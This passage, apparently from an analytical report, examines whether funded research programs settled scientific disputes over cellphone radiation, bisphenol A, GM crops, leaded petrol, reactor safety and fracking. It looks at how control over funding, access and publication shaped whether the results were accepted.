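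The FDA had requested the study but rejected the new grade. Its officials disagreed that the study gave clear evidence even in rodents, and they considered existing limits on phones acceptable. Jeffrey Shuren, who led the agency's work on radiation, said the findings "should not be applied to human cellphone usage", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Agencies Split Over Cell Phone Cancer Risk* (2018). The toxicologists had also warned against comparing the animals' exposure directly with that of phone users, but they did not think this weakened their conclusion about the rats.

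Much depends on a few tumours. At the highest exposure, 5 of 90 male rats developed the heart tumour with one type of phone signal and 6 of 90 with the other, compared with none of the 90 unexposed males. In the program's earlier studies, about 1.3 per cent of untreated males had the tumour. At that rate, 90 rats should produce about one case, and the chance of five or more is below 1 per cent. However, by the statistical rule of three, finding no tumours in 90 rats is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.3 per cent, and at that rate the chance of five or more cases is almost one in five. In one of the earlier control groups, 6 per cent of the males had the tumour.

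Similar counts for the two signals make chance less likely, but both comparisons relied on the same 90 unexposed rats. Those rats also died younger than the exposed ones, so they had less time to develop tumours, though the researchers adjusted for this statistically. The obvious way to find out who was right was to repeat the experiment with a larger control group. The National Toxicology Program built a smaller exposure system for follow-up work but found it difficult and expensive to run, and said in 2024 that it planned no more studies of this kind.

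### The British program and the evidence from people

In 2000 a British expert group under Sir William Stewart, a biologist and former government chief scientific adviser, found no general risk from mobile phones but advised, as a precaution, that children should avoid non-essential calls. It also proposed a research program, which became the Mobile Telecommunications and Health Research Programme. The government and the phone companies shared the cost, and an independent committee chose the projects so that the companies could not. The program spent £13.6 million over about eleven years.

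The program funded many studies of people, including experiments on volunteers who believed that phone signals gave them headaches or other symptoms. In blind tests, these volunteers could not tell whether a signal was on, and they felt just as unwell when it was off. Another study compared 1,397 young children who had cancer with 5,588 who did not, and found no link between the disease and how close their mothers had lived to a phone mast during pregnancy. The program's final report in 2014 found no evidence of harm.

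Brain tumours can take many years to develop, and few people had used a mobile phone for long when the research began. The British program therefore helped to start COSMOS, an international study that follows phone users over time. This design avoided a weakness of earlier studies, which had asked people with tumours to remember their phone use from years before. In 2024 the COSMOS researchers reported on more than 250,000 people in five countries and found no increase in brain tumours among the heaviest users.

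A 2024 review for the World Health Organization covered studies of people and concluded with moderate confidence that mobile phones do not increase the risk of brain cancer. A 2025 review, also for the WHO, covered animal experiments and concluded with high confidence that radio waves can cause heart and brain tumours in male rats. Both conclusions could be correct, since rats receiving whole-body doses may react differently from people holding phones.

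The dispute returned to American politics in September 2026, when HHS (2026), the federal health department under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., asked experts and the public for evidence on wireless radiation and other electromagnetic fields. Etzel (2026), in *RFK Jr. takes step toward renewed electromagnetic radiation rules*, described the request as a possible step toward regulation, while IFLScience's *As RFK Jr. Opens Inquiry On Disputed Health Effects Of Cellphone Radiation* (2026) doubted that it would add much to existing studies. Pappas, in *RFK, Jr., is focusing attention on electromagnetic fields*, noted that low-quality studies have been a problem in the field. The inquiry is at an early stage, and without new experiments it is unlikely to resolve the argument about how to interpret past studies.

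The evidence on phones was the reverse of the evidence on power lines. For power lines, human studies suggested harm and animal studies did not, and the National Research Council relied on the animal studies. For phones, rats developed tumours but human studies did not suggest harm, and the FDA relied on the human studies. Both judgements are defensible, because the human studies of power lines measured exposure poorly, while those of phones are now large and the rats received unrealistic doses. But a suspicious member of the public could fairly observe that officials had favoured the reassuring evidence both times, and neither program had said in advance how it would weigh animal studies against human ones.

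### Bisphenol A: one set of rats, two sets of scientists

Manufacturers use bisphenol A to make hard clear plastic and the coatings inside food cans, and small amounts pass into food. It weakly imitates the hormone oestrogen. By the 2000s many university scientists had reported effects in animals at doses that regulators considered safe. Regulators gave more weight to a few large studies that followed official guidelines and found no effects at those doses. The regulators complained that the university experiments were small and hard to repeat. The university scientists replied that the guidelines called for crude measurements, such as organ weight, which would miss subtle hormonal damage.

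CLARITY-BPA, a joint program of the FDA, the National Toxicology Program and NIEHS, tried to make the two kinds of study differ only in what the scientists measured. An FDA laboratory in Arkansas bred all the rats. Staff gave some of them bisphenol A by tube at one of five daily doses, from 2.5 to 25,000 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, each ten times the one before. Other rats received only the carrier liquid, and two groups received ethinyl oestradiol, the oestrogen in contraceptive pills, to check that the animals could respond to a hormone. Dosing began in pregnancy. It stopped at weaning for some offspring and continued for up to two years for others.

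The FDA's scientists carried out the guideline study. Fourteen university teams received animals or tissue from the same breeding program and used their own methods to study organs such as the brain, prostate, ovaries and mammary glands. They had to deposit their raw data with the National Toxicology Program before learning which dose each animal had received, which stopped either side from adjusting its measurements to fit the result it wanted.

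The guideline results came out in 2018. The FDA's scientists found some statistically significant differences between dosed and undosed rats, but no consistent pattern. For example, among females that stopped receiving bisphenol A at weaning, mammary cancer was more common at the lowest dose than in undosed rats, but not at the higher doses. The scientists thought this was probably due to chance. The FDA said the study supported its view that authorised uses were safe.

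University scientists drew the opposite conclusion. In 2020 Heindel and colleagues combined results from several of the teams and reported effects in a number of organs at the lowest dose, 2.5 micrograms. They said hormones often have effects at low doses that weaken or reverse at high ones, because the body reduces its response when the signal is too strong. They therefore saw the mammary cancers as support for their own findings.

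Chance could produce some of these differences. If scientists compare each of five doses with undosed rats and accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm each time, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 per cent (the true figure differs somewhat because all five comparisons use the same undosed rats). A hundred measurements would give 500 comparisons and about 25 false alarms. A regulator who expects harm to increase with dose can discard most of them because they don't fit that pattern. But the same rule would discard a real effect that occurred only at low doses, so the FDA could not use it to answer the university scientists. Those scientists had the better argument if effects clustered at the lowest dose, since false alarms should be spread fairly evenly over all five doses.

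The two sides also disagreed about whether the experiment worked. The higher dose of ethinyl oestradiol produced clear effects, which the FDA took as proof that the rats were sensitive enough. Critics pointed out that the lower dose produced few effects, and that this strain of rat was known to respond weakly to oestrogens in some organs. In an earlier study at the same laboratory, undosed rats had bisphenol A in their blood at levels similar to those in rats on the lowest dose. If that happened again, comparisons with the undosed rats would hide an effect. This is close to Collins's experimenters' regress, since each side judged the rats by whether the results matched what it expected.

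The program had planned a joint report combining the guideline and university results. In 2021 the National Toxicology Program instead published a compendium that listed the findings side by side and left readers to weigh them.

### Europe decides on other evidence

EFSA went much further than the FDA. In April 2023 it cut its estimate of how much bisphenol A people can safely consume each day by a factor of 20,000, from 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight to 0.2 nanograms. Most Europeans were consuming far more than the new limit.

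EFSA based its limit on a mouse study, not on CLARITY. In that study, young mice exposed to bisphenol A had more of a type of immune cell that contributes to inflammation. EFSA estimated that a daily dose of about 0.53 micrograms per kilogram could raise the number of these cells by 40 per cent. Mice clear the chemical faster than people do, so EFSA multiplied the dose by 0.0155 to get a human equivalent of 8.2 nanograms per kilogram. It then divided by 50 to allow for differences between species and individuals and for other uncertainties, and rounded the result to 0.2 nanograms per kilogram. CLARITY could not have confirmed or refuted the mouse finding, because it used rats and its lowest dose was almost five times the mouse dose.

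Germany's risk assessment institute, the BfR, accepted that the old limit was too high but thought EFSA had lowered it too far. It argued that an increase in these immune cells had not been shown to cause disease, and proposed a limit of 200 nanograms, a thousand times higher than EFSA's. The European Medicines Agency also objected to EFSA's method.

The European Commission sided with EFSA and in December 2024 adopted a ban on bisphenol A in most materials that touch food, including can linings and plastic bottles. The ban took effect in January 2025, but manufacturers had 18 months to comply for most products and longer for some that were hard to replace. France had already banned the chemical from food packaging in 2015. The FDA had ended its approval for baby bottles and infant formula packaging more than ten years before the European ban, after manufacturers abandoned those uses, but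 it did not follow Europe in banning its other uses.

Bisphenol A was banned from most food cans in the European Union while the United States still considered it safe enough for them. European law lets governments restrict a substance while its effects are still uncertain, and can makers had been developing alternative coatings for years. Those conditions probably contributed as much to the ban as the mouse study did. The ban settled European policy even though important experts still objected. The large joint study that was supposed to settle the dispute had contributed little to the intake limit behind the ban.

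### What opponents would have to agree before the experiment

CLARITY had some features of an adversarial collaboration, a study that opponents design together after agreeing what each possible result would show. The psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez completed an early, successful one in 1988. They had reached opposite conclusions about whether people work harder towards goals they helped to set, so they designed new experiments together, with their colleague Edwin Locke as a neutral third party. They discovered that Latham had explained the assigned goals politely while Erez had given curt orders, and that this difference accounted for most of the conflict between their results.

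The method does not always work so well. In 2025, supporters of two rival theories of consciousness published in *Nature* a joint experiment on 256 people. The results contradicted important predictions that each side had written down beforehand. Neither side gave up, but everyone could see which predictions had failed, and it was harder for either side to claim it had expected the result.

CLARITY's scientists agreed on the doses and shared the animals, and blinding kept them honest. They left open most of the points that they later fought over:

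| Disputed point | What a full adversarial collaboration would have fixed |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the rats | How strongly each organ had to respond to ethinyl oestradiol for a negative result to count |
| Contamination | How much bisphenol A in undosed rats would make a comparison invalid |
| Many measurements | A short list of decisive outcomes, with the rest treated as exploratory |
| Effects only at low doses | Whether such an effect counted as harm, and who would repeat the test |
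| Conflicting results | How to combine the guideline and university findings, and who would referee |

Agreement on the fourth point would have been especially valuable. In 2012, before there were any results to defend, the sides could have agreed that if an effect appeared only at the lowest dose, they would run a second experiment with more rats at that dose. If the mammary cancers had appeared again, the FDA would have found them hard to dismiss, and if they had not, the university scientists would have lost some of their best evidence.

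Manufacturers, regulators and some university scientists might have refused such terms, since people who think the evidence already supports them have little to gain from a new test. A government that funds the research has some power over this, because it can make agreement on the terms a condition of the grant.

The other two programs needed different agreements. The two sides in the power-line dispute would have had to agree on how many negative animal studies, at what field strengths, would outweigh a doubled risk of leukaemia in children. They would probably have found that the planned experiments could not answer everyone's doubts, and might have spent more on studying how else homes near power lines differed from other homes. For mobile phones, the FDA could have said in 1999 which tumours in rats, at which exposures, would lead it to reconsider the limits for people. If no result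 would have led it to reconsider them, it had little reason to request a $30 million study of rats and mice.

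## Did field trials and a moratorium settle the dispute over genetically modified crops?

The phone and bisphenol A programs ended with scientists arguing over what the results meant, partly because nobody had tied the results to a decision beforehand. Britain's field trials of GM crops, which began in 1999, were more closely tied to policy. Companies agreed not to market the crops until the trials had finished, and ministers then used the results to oppose two crops and accept a third, which no farmer ever grew commercially. Swiss voters banned GM crops in 2005. The government paid for research during the ban, and parliament has kept extending the ban although the research found no danger that would justify it.

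### Holding the crops back

The British trials covered beet, maize and oilseed rape genetically modified to survive a weedkiller that kills most other plants. Farmers growing ordinary varieties spray mostly around sowing time, and weeds that come up later often live long enough to set seed. With the GM varieties, farmers could spray again once the crop was growing and kill those weeds too, which would help the crop but leave less food for insects and birds.

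English Nature, the government's wildlife adviser, raised this concern with ministers in 1998, when farmland wildlife was already in decline. Squire, an ecologist who worked on the trials, writes in *Some personal remarks on the Farm Scale Evaluations of GMHT crops* that the years when farmers grew beet, rape and similar crops as a break from cereals were probably the last general opportunity for broad-leaved weeds to recover their numbers.

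One GM maize already had European marketing approval, so the government negotiated with SCIMAC, a group representing seed companies, farmers and others in the supply chain. According to Hansard (1999), the official record of Parliament, a renewed agreement of 5 November 1999 ruled out general cultivation for the three years of the trials. The companies could make no direct commercial gain from the test crops. The agreement was voluntary, but it also covered the approved maize and was to last until the trials were complete (Hansard, 2001). It therefore worked as an interim rule with a clear end point, which the first recombinant DNA guidelines had lacked.

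### Two halves of a field

The trials, known as the Farm Scale Evaluations, cost roughly £6 million. According to *An introduction to the farm-scale evaluations of genetically modified herbicide-tolerant crops*, the scientists tested one hypothesis, that the management of GM and conventional varieties does not differ in its effect on the number and variety of wild plants and invertebrates. The paper describes the project as a study of crop management rather than of genetic modification. Squire defends this narrow focus by saying that smaller experiments had found little or no ecological effect from the added gene itself. Any harm would probably come from the weedkiller that the gene allowed farmers to use.

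The scientists split a field on each farm in two and randomly chose which half would get the GM variety. The farmer managed both halves as a commercial crop. The two halves had similar soil, weather and history, so comparing them removed much of the variation between farms. For the GM maize, the manufacturer proposed how to use the weedkiller, and the scientific committee overseeing the trials accepted that this would control weeds at a reasonable cost.

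Weeds also vary a good deal within a field, which is why the scientists wanted 60 to 75 fields for each crop. In their later results for beet, 61 fields had on average 21 per cent fewer weed seeds in the soil on the GM half a year after the crop, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 8 to 33 per cent fewer. Because the width of such an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of fields, a quarter as many fields would have made it about twice as wide, from roughly 43 per cent fewer seeds to 8 per cent more. The scientists could not then have ruled out that there was no effect. Perry, Rothery and colleagues (2003), in *Design, analysis and statistical power of the Farm-Scale Evaluations*, compared their trials with 82 earlier field experiments in ecology and found that the trials of spring crops had more than three times as many repetitions as the largest of them.

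edie's *GM committee publishes rules for next year's UK trials* reported that the steering committee included scientists from English Nature, the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds and the Game Conservancy Trust. The committee planned for more sites than it needed because it expected protesters to destroy some. Protesters attacked several, but Squire says the trials lost very little data as a result.

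### Results by crop

The results for the three spring-sown crops came out on 16 October 2003. Heard, Hawes and colleagues (2003), in *Weeds in fields with contrasting conventional and genetically modified herbicide-tolerant crops*, followed the weeds through the season. In beet, the GM half at first had far more weeds, because farmers had already sprayed the conventional half. This reversed once farmers sprayed the GM half with the broad-spectrum weedkiller. By late season the GM beet and rape had fewer weeds than the conventional crops, and those weeds shed between a sixth and a third as much seed. In maize, the GM half had more weeds all season.

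Firbank, Rothery and colleagues (2005), in *Effects of genetically modified herbicide-tolerant cropping systems on weed seedbanks*, went back to the same fields for two more years to count the seeds left in the soil:

| Crop | Seed shed by weeds, GM half against conventional half | Weed seeds in soil after one year | Weed seeds in soil after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beet | one-third to one-sixth | 21% fewer | 5% fewer (could be chance) |
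| Spring oilseed rape | one-third to one-sixth | 22% fewer | 20% fewer |
| Maize | 87% more | 23% more | 33% more |

The effect in oilseed rape lasted, and Firbank and colleagues expected it to grow if farmers planted the GM variety every time they grew rape in their rotation. Results published in 2005 for a fourth crop, autumn-sown rape, also showed a loss of broad-leaved weed seeds that lasted at least two years. The effect in beet had mostly disappeared by the second year, and the scientists could not explain why.

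These differences were smaller than those between crop species. The environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, told Parliament that the trial crops with the best and worst results for wildlife were both conventional. Growers of those two crops had not been asked to prove anything before planting.

### The problem with the maize

GM maize did well in the trials partly because the weedkillers used on conventional maize killed so many weeds. In three-quarters of the maize fields, farmers had sprayed the conventional half with atrazine, a persistent weedkiller. On 3 October 2003, thirteen days before the results came out, the European Union decided to phase atrazine out. The environment minister, Elliot Morley, replied in Hansard (2003) that the scientists had set out to compare practices current at the time, and that the last maize trial had ended a year before the decision. That cleared the scientists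 of blame, but ministers were deciding about future crops, and farmers would soon be unable to grow conventional maize the way they had in most of the trials.

The scientists went back to their data and compared the GM maize with conventional maize sprayed with other products. The Independent reported that GM fields still had about 1.5 times as much wildlife, an advantage about a third smaller than before. But the reanalysis was a forecast rather than a test. Only four of its fields had used no weedkiller from atrazine's chemical family, and those four had the most weeds of any conventional maize. The scientists expected most farmers to replace atrazine with something harsher than what those four fields had received. That was plausible, and Morley also thought the most likely replacement was another product sprayed before weeds emerge, but the scientists had said they needed sixty fields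 and had only four.

The House of Commons Environmental Audit Committee published a report on 5 March 2004, the same day as the reanalysis. Kirby's *GM crop go-ahead 'irresponsible'* (2004) reports that the committee unanimously called the maize comparison invalid and asked for new trials lasting at least four years. It also wanted ministers to decide first who would pay if GM pollen or seed contaminated other farmers' crops. Times Higher Education's *Royal Society clashes with UK Parliamentary Committee over farm scale GM trials* (2004) adds the complaints that the scientists had not measured yields properly and had compared GM crops only with conventional farming, not with organic farming or other methods kinder to wildlife.

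The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, demanded that the committee withdraw its criticism. The society's president, Robert May, asked why the committee's members had not questioned the scientists in person. His complaint about procedure was fair, and the committee was wrong to cast doubt on all the results when its main technical objection applied only to maize. But more field trials would not have settled the committee's point about organic farming, because whether a new crop should do better than current practice or the best available practice is a choice about the purpose of farming.

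### An approval that nobody used

Ministers acted before this argument ended. On 9 March, four days after the committee reported, Beckett announced that Britain would oppose growing the GM beet and spring rape anywhere in the European Union if farmers managed them as in the trials. The government's scientific advisers had recommended this in January. Beckett agreed in principle to the maize, Chardon LL, provided that farmers grew it as in the trials or in some other way that did no harm, and that its owner studied what replaced atrazine (Hansard, 2004). The existing consent ran only until October 2006, and Beckett expected no planting before spring 2005. Cabinet committee minutes leaked in February showed that ministers had settled on this policy before the March report.

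On 31 March Bayer CropScience, which owned the maize, abandoned it. Times Higher Education's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* (2004) quotes the company's complaint that the conditions meant "yet another open-ended period of delay" and would make a five-year-old variety unprofitable. Morley replied that the government had always left the market to decide whether the crop was worth growing. Hansard (2004) shows that by May no applications remained for planting in 2005. Two decades later Britain still had no commercial GM crop.

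The trials are partly responsible for that delay. Plant breeders constantly replace old varieties with better ones, so a company that waits five years for permission may end up with an outdated variety. But the prime minister's strategy unit had concluded in 2003 that the GM crops then available offered British farmers only small and limited benefits. Britain lost little by waiting for these crops, and probably avoided a loss of wildlife from two of them.

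### What the trials left out

The trials did settle policy on beet and spring rape, and they left little doubt that the new spraying methods would change how many weeds survived. Even opponents of GM crops relied on those results. In *Approval and withdrawal of GM crops in the UK* (2004), the campaign group Scientists for Global Responsibility cited the harm from beet and rape as established, then called the maize trials invalid. The group had a real reason for treating maize differently, since the atrazine problem did not affect the other crops, although its position looks like judging an experiment by its result. Some supporters of the technology were also unhappy. Squire recalls that 114 scientists wrote to the prime minister deploring the hostile headlines, and wonders where they had been while campaigners were attacking the trials.

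Much of the public's unease was about matters the scientists had not been asked to study. A separate science review had found no verified illness from seven years of people and animals eating GM crops. A government-funded public debate, "GM Nation?", found little support for early planting. People who already followed the subject were more hostile, and others seemed to become more hostile as they learned more. Ministers correctly insisted that the debate had never been a referendum, but they had no plan for what to do if most people simply did not want the crops.

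Contamination was also unresolved. Squire's institute found that rape pollen caused some cross-pollination even several kilometres away. Seeds that fall in a field can also sprout there years later. In 2003 the scientists advised that rape sown in the old trial fields after only two years might contain more than 1 per cent GM plants, and the government asked farmers not to sow it. Squire thought that GM and ordinary rape could coexist in the same district under a threshold of about 1 per cent, but that a farmer could not switch quickly between them on the same land. In March 2004 Beckett said that the GM industry would have to fund any compensation for farmers who lost money through contamination, but she had yet to consult on how a scheme might work.

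*The field-scale evaluation of herbicide-tolerant genetically modified crops conducted in the UK* praises the trials as pioneering but concludes that nobody is likely to repeat them on that scale soon, because of the cost, the time and campaigners' reaction.

### Switzerland's moratorium

On 27 November 2005 Swiss voters went against the government's advice and approved a five-year moratorium on growing GM crops commercially. It won 55.7 per cent of the vote and a majority in every canton. Farmers' and consumers' organisations had campaigned for it alongside environmental groups. The moratorium still allowed shops to sell approved GM food and scientists to run field experiments.

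The government then ordered a research program on the benefits and risks of GM plants, known as NRP 59, which had a budget of 12 million Swiss francs and funded about 30 projects between 2007 and 2011. Some of the scientists grew wheat with an extra gene against mildew, a fungal disease. In the greenhouse the gene protected the wheat and improved its yield. Outdoors it still protected the wheat, but some of the modified lines yielded up to 56 per cent less than ordinary wheat and suffered far more from ergot, another fungus. Greenhouse tests alone would have missed this problem, though it concerned particular plants and was not evidence that GM crops in general are dangerous. Masked activists destroyed part of the wheat trial in 2008. Thomas Bernauer, a political scientist in Zurich, and colleagues later calculated that for every euro spent on the research itself, security for the wheat trials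 cost another 78 cents.

The final report, published in August 2012, found no harm to health or the environment from genetic modification as such. Farmers could feasibly grow GM and ordinary crops in the same country if they kept them apart, though this would be harder where fields were small. The GM crops then on the market would bring Swiss farmers only modest economic benefits. The program's leaders saw no scientific reason to prolong the moratorium and recommended that Switzerland judge each crop on its merits under its existing gene technology law.

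Parliament extended the moratorium anyway:

| Decision | Moratorium to last until |
|---|---|
| Popular vote, 2005 | November 2010 |
| Parliament, 2010 | November 2013 |
| Parliament, 2012 | end of 2017 |
| Parliament, 2017 | end of 2021 |
| Parliament, 2021 | end of 2025 |
| Parliament, 2025 | end of 2030 |

This could be read as politicians ignoring research they had paid for. The 2010 extension is the strongest support for this reading, because its stated purpose was to give the program time to finish. Yet within months of the results, parliament voted to extend the moratorium for four more years. In 2017 it also rejected a government proposal to let farmers grow GM crops in designated areas once the moratorium ended. Parliament did pay for a guarded site in Zurich where scientists could run field experiments protected from vandals.

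But the voters of 2005 had not made the ban conditional on a finding of harm. The initiative was about food from farming without genetic engineering. Swiss farmers, whose high costs keep them from competing with imports on price, saw a commercial advantage in selling produce as GM-free. Many of their customers, like the shoppers in Sarewitz's polls, would have objected to even a safe GM crop. Parliament could also use the program's own economic findings to support the ban. If the available crops would earn farmers little, the country gave up little by banning them.

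The second reading explains six decisions in a row better than the first, but it suggests that the program studied the wrong question. Evidence of serious harm would have strengthened the ban, but evidence of safety was never likely to end it. Evidence of a large benefit might have ended it. For example, a potato that needed much less fungicide would appeal to some of the farmers and environmentalists who supported the moratorium, and keeping the ban would then be harder than it was in 2012. In 2010, members of parliament should have admitted that they were not waiting to learn whether the crops were safe.

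### Feeding studies after Séralini

In September 2012 the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini and colleagues reported that rats fed a GM maize called NK603 for two years developed more tumours and died sooner than other rats. Photographs of the tumours appeared around the world, and Kenya banned imports of GM food, citing the study. The study had only ten rats of each sex in each group, and it used a strain that often develops tumours with age, whatever it eats. The European Food Safety Authority dismissed the findings, and the journal retracted the paper in 2013, though another journal republished it the next year.

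The European Union paid for two projects to re-examine the safety of GM maize, and the French government paid for a third. In the first European project, GRACE, scientists fed rats a different GM maize for 90 days, and for a year in one trial. In the second, G-TwYST, scientists tested NK603 itself for two years, with 50 rats of each sex in each group. They consulted critics and other interested parties on the plans before starting. Scientists found no harm from the maize in either European project or in the six-month French study.

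The two-year study had five times as many animals in each group as Séralini's, which made it much stronger evidence, and regulators treated the question about NK603 as closed. The study had less influence on the rules. In 2013 the European Commission had made a 90-day rat study compulsory for most new GM crops and promised to review the requirement once GRACE reported. Both European projects concluded that such studies add little unless earlier tests give a specific reason for concern, but the Commission kept the requirement. Kenya lifted its ban only in October 2022, during a severe drought and four years after the two-year study's results.

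European governments dealt with the wider dispute through a 2015 law that let member states ban the cultivation of an approved GM crop without showing that it was dangerous. They could instead cite reasons such as farming policy, land use or economic effects. More than half of the member states used the law within months, as did Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

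## Who controlled the research, and did independence make the results accepted?

The European Union paid for the two-year rat study of NK603 maize, so critics could hardly dismiss it as a seed company's work. People often call research independent for this kind of reason, but funding is only one way to control a study. A company or government agency can also appoint the researchers, set the question, refuse access to the technology or its data, or decide what the researchers publish. Different organizations often hold these five powers, so critics who check only the funding can miss the one that matters.

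### Leaded petrol and the right to approve publication

In 1922 chemists at General Motors discovered that adding tetraethyl lead, a poisonous liquid, to petrol stopped the "knock" that limited engine power. A chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably collect in busy streets. One official suggested experiments, but the director of the responsible division objected that they might take a year and preferred to rely on industry data. When the Surgeon General asked the manufacturers about safety, Thomas Midgley, one of the chemists, admitted that they had done no experiments. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923.

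GM then arranged for the US Bureau of Mines to study the exhaust. GM paid for the work, and the Bureau provided its laboratories and the authority of the government's name. The historians Rosner and Markowitz, in *A 'Gift of God'?*, used government archives to trace how the terms changed. The first agreement, in September 1923, left the Bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. In June 1924 GM gained the right to comment on manuscripts before publication. Two months later the new Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, asked for "comment, criticism, and approval", and the Bureau agreed, which allowed the company to veto a government report on the safety of its own product.

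In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey died of lead poisoning and 35 others fell seriously ill. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau announced that exhaust from leaded petrol posed little danger to the public. This reassured few critics. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, objected to both the company's funding and the design of the experiments. Alice Hamilton, a leading authority on industrial lead poisoning, wanted an investigation by a public body that nobody could suspect of bias.

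In May 1925 Ethyl suspended sales, and the Surgeon General held a conference of manufacturers, scientists and labour representatives. The conference asked for a committee of seven experts to investigate and report by the following January if possible. Its resolution specified that only public funds should pay for the investigation, according to the U.S. Public Health Service's *Report Surgeon General's Ad Hoc Committee on Tetraethyl Lead* (1959).

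Government doctors examined 252 men in Ohio, where some drivers had used leaded petrol since 1923. The examining doctors did not know which men had handled leaded petrol, and a group from factories with known lead dust showed that the tests could detect poisoning. Lead in the men's faeces exceeded 0.3 milligrams per gram of ash in 15 per cent of garage and filling-station workers who handled leaded petrol, 6 per cent of those who handled ordinary petrol, and more than 80 per cent of the factory workers. But the 6 per cent was only about one man, because the ordinary-petrol group had just 21 garage workers.

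The doctors found no clear symptoms of lead poisoning in the 134 drivers and garage workers, who had typically been exposed to leaded petrol for about two years. By the rule of three, this result is compatible with a poisoning rate of up to 2.2 per cent over that period. It also provided no evidence about children, or about what would happen once most cars used the fuel.

The committee knew this and warned in its January 1926 report that small amounts of stored lead might eventually cause chronic disease, although it found "at present no good grounds" for a ban. It urged Congress to pay for further research under the Surgeon General. The U.S. Public Health Service published the study that June as *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926). Sales resumed, and within a few years nearly all American petrol contained lead, according to Environmental History's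 *Ethyl lead gas history*.

The public research did not continue. Robert Kehoe, a scientist who worked for Ethyl, explained that the industry would instead pay for further studies under the supervision of the Public Health Service. Rosner and Markowitz report that Kehoe's study found no evidence of a hazard. Industry-funded scientists dominated the subject for about four decades.

In 1958 Ethyl asked the Surgeon General whether it could raise the maximum concentration of tetraethyl lead from 3 to 4 cubic centimetres per gallon. American use had grown from one million pounds in 1926 to 510 million in 1956. A new committee called it "regrettable" that nobody had done the research recommended in 1926, because measurements from that time would have shown whether people now carried more lead. It noted that some authorities thought Americans were already close to the limit of what they could safely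 absorb. The manufacturers supplied much of the committee's evidence, and Kehoe attended as Ethyl's medical consultant. The committee said a conclusive answer was impossible but accepted the increase, provided it was gradual. Ethyl then told its American customers they could use up to 4 cubic centimetres.

In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had measured lead in seawater and polar snow, argued that industry had raised the amount of lead in people's bodies far above its natural level. American regulators began reducing lead in petrol in the 1970s and banned it from fuel for ordinary cars in 1996. Rosner and Markowitz blame the scientists of 1925 for accepting a study too short to answer the question. Their criticism is a little harsh, since the committee said plainly what its study could not detect and asked for a longer one. Congress and the Public Health Service made the worse mistake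 by letting a seven-month study serve as the permanent answer.

### Reactor safety inside the Atomic Energy Commission

The Ethyl Corporation gained influence over research by paying for it, while the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had all five powers by law. Congress created the AEC in 1946, when the government had a virtual monopoly on atomic technology, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history of the period. A 1954 law opened the field to private companies and required the AEC both to encourage nuclear power and to regulate it. The AEC also owned the laboratories that did most of the safety research.

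The conflict became public over emergency core cooling, the system that floods a reactor with water if a pipe breaks. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, much of the emergency water escaped through the break instead of reaching the simulated core. The AEC issued interim rules in June 1971. The Union of Concerned Scientists attacked them as inadequate, and scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of its doubts.

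The AEC opened a public hearing on the rules in January 1972. Ford and Kendall (1974), who took part for the Union of Concerned Scientists, record that the board hearing the evidence consisted of AEC employees. The participants were the agency's regulatory staff, four reactor manufacturers, eighteen electricity companies and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups. The agency's expert advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, did not want to argue in public. They told the AEC's chairman that the public should see their advice only in written reports that represented a consensus (*ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing*, 1972). This would have hidden any disagreement among them, which the other participants most needed to hear about.

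The hearing continued at intervals until July 1973. Under questioning, several laboratory scientists said the interim rules were not cautious enough. At the end of the year the AEC tightened them. For instance, it lowered the highest permitted temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. The hearing improved the rules, but the critics did not accept the new limits or the AEC's right to set them.

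Weinberg had thought experiments could answer this question, and the AEC had started planning a suitable one in the early 1960s, but engineers did not run it with a working reactor core until December 1978. The fuel stayed much cooler than the licensing calculations had assumed, which suggests the critics had been too pessimistic. An agency with separate money for safety research might have shown this before the hearings, but the AEC had given priority to developing new reactors.

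The AEC's draft study of the overall risk of reactor accidents had a similar reception. In November 1974 the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, said that it seriously underestimated the hazard (Gruss, 1974, *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report*). Congress had already voted to abolish the agency. The law review article *The Energy Reorganization Act Of 1974* examines the criticism behind that decision. In January 1975 the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety rules, while another agency promoted nuclear power.

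The new commission inherited the AEC's regulatory staff and published the final version of the risk study. But it later asked outside scientists to review the work, and they found that the study had greatly understated its own uncertainty. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its support for the study's summary. The AEC would have found this harder because it also had to promote the technology. Separating the two roles did not end the dispute, however, and the accident at Three Mile Island that March made many more people distrust the industry and its regulators.

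### Hydraulic fracturing and the missing wells

In hydraulic fracturing, companies pump water, sand and chemicals into rock at high pressure to release oil or gas. Congress asked the EPA in 2009 to study whether this harmed drinking water, according to the American Geosciences Institute (2016), and the agency began work in 2010. The EPA used public money, appointed its own scientists and planned the research. But it depended on drilling companies for access to wells, much as government AI institutes depend on AI companies for access to models.

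Access mattered because groundwater can contain methane, salt and metals before anyone drills. If scientists find them in a household's water after drilling, the company can say they were always there. The EPA therefore planned "prospective" case studies, in which scientists would test water near a site before drilling, during fracturing and afterwards. It never carried them out because the agency and the companies could not agree on suitable sites. The EPA had to rely mostly on existing records and on investigations of places where people had already complained.

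A progress report in December 2012 gave no conclusions. EPA's draft *Assessment of the Potential Impacts of Hydraulic Fracturing for Oil and Gas* (2015), released in June, described cases of contamination, but the press release emphasised that fracturing had not "led to widespread, systemic impacts" on drinking water. APM Reports (2016) compared this release with the one for the final report, which instead emphasised that fracturing can affect drinking water. Its journalists also obtained documents showing that officials had made late changes to the draft that played down the risk.

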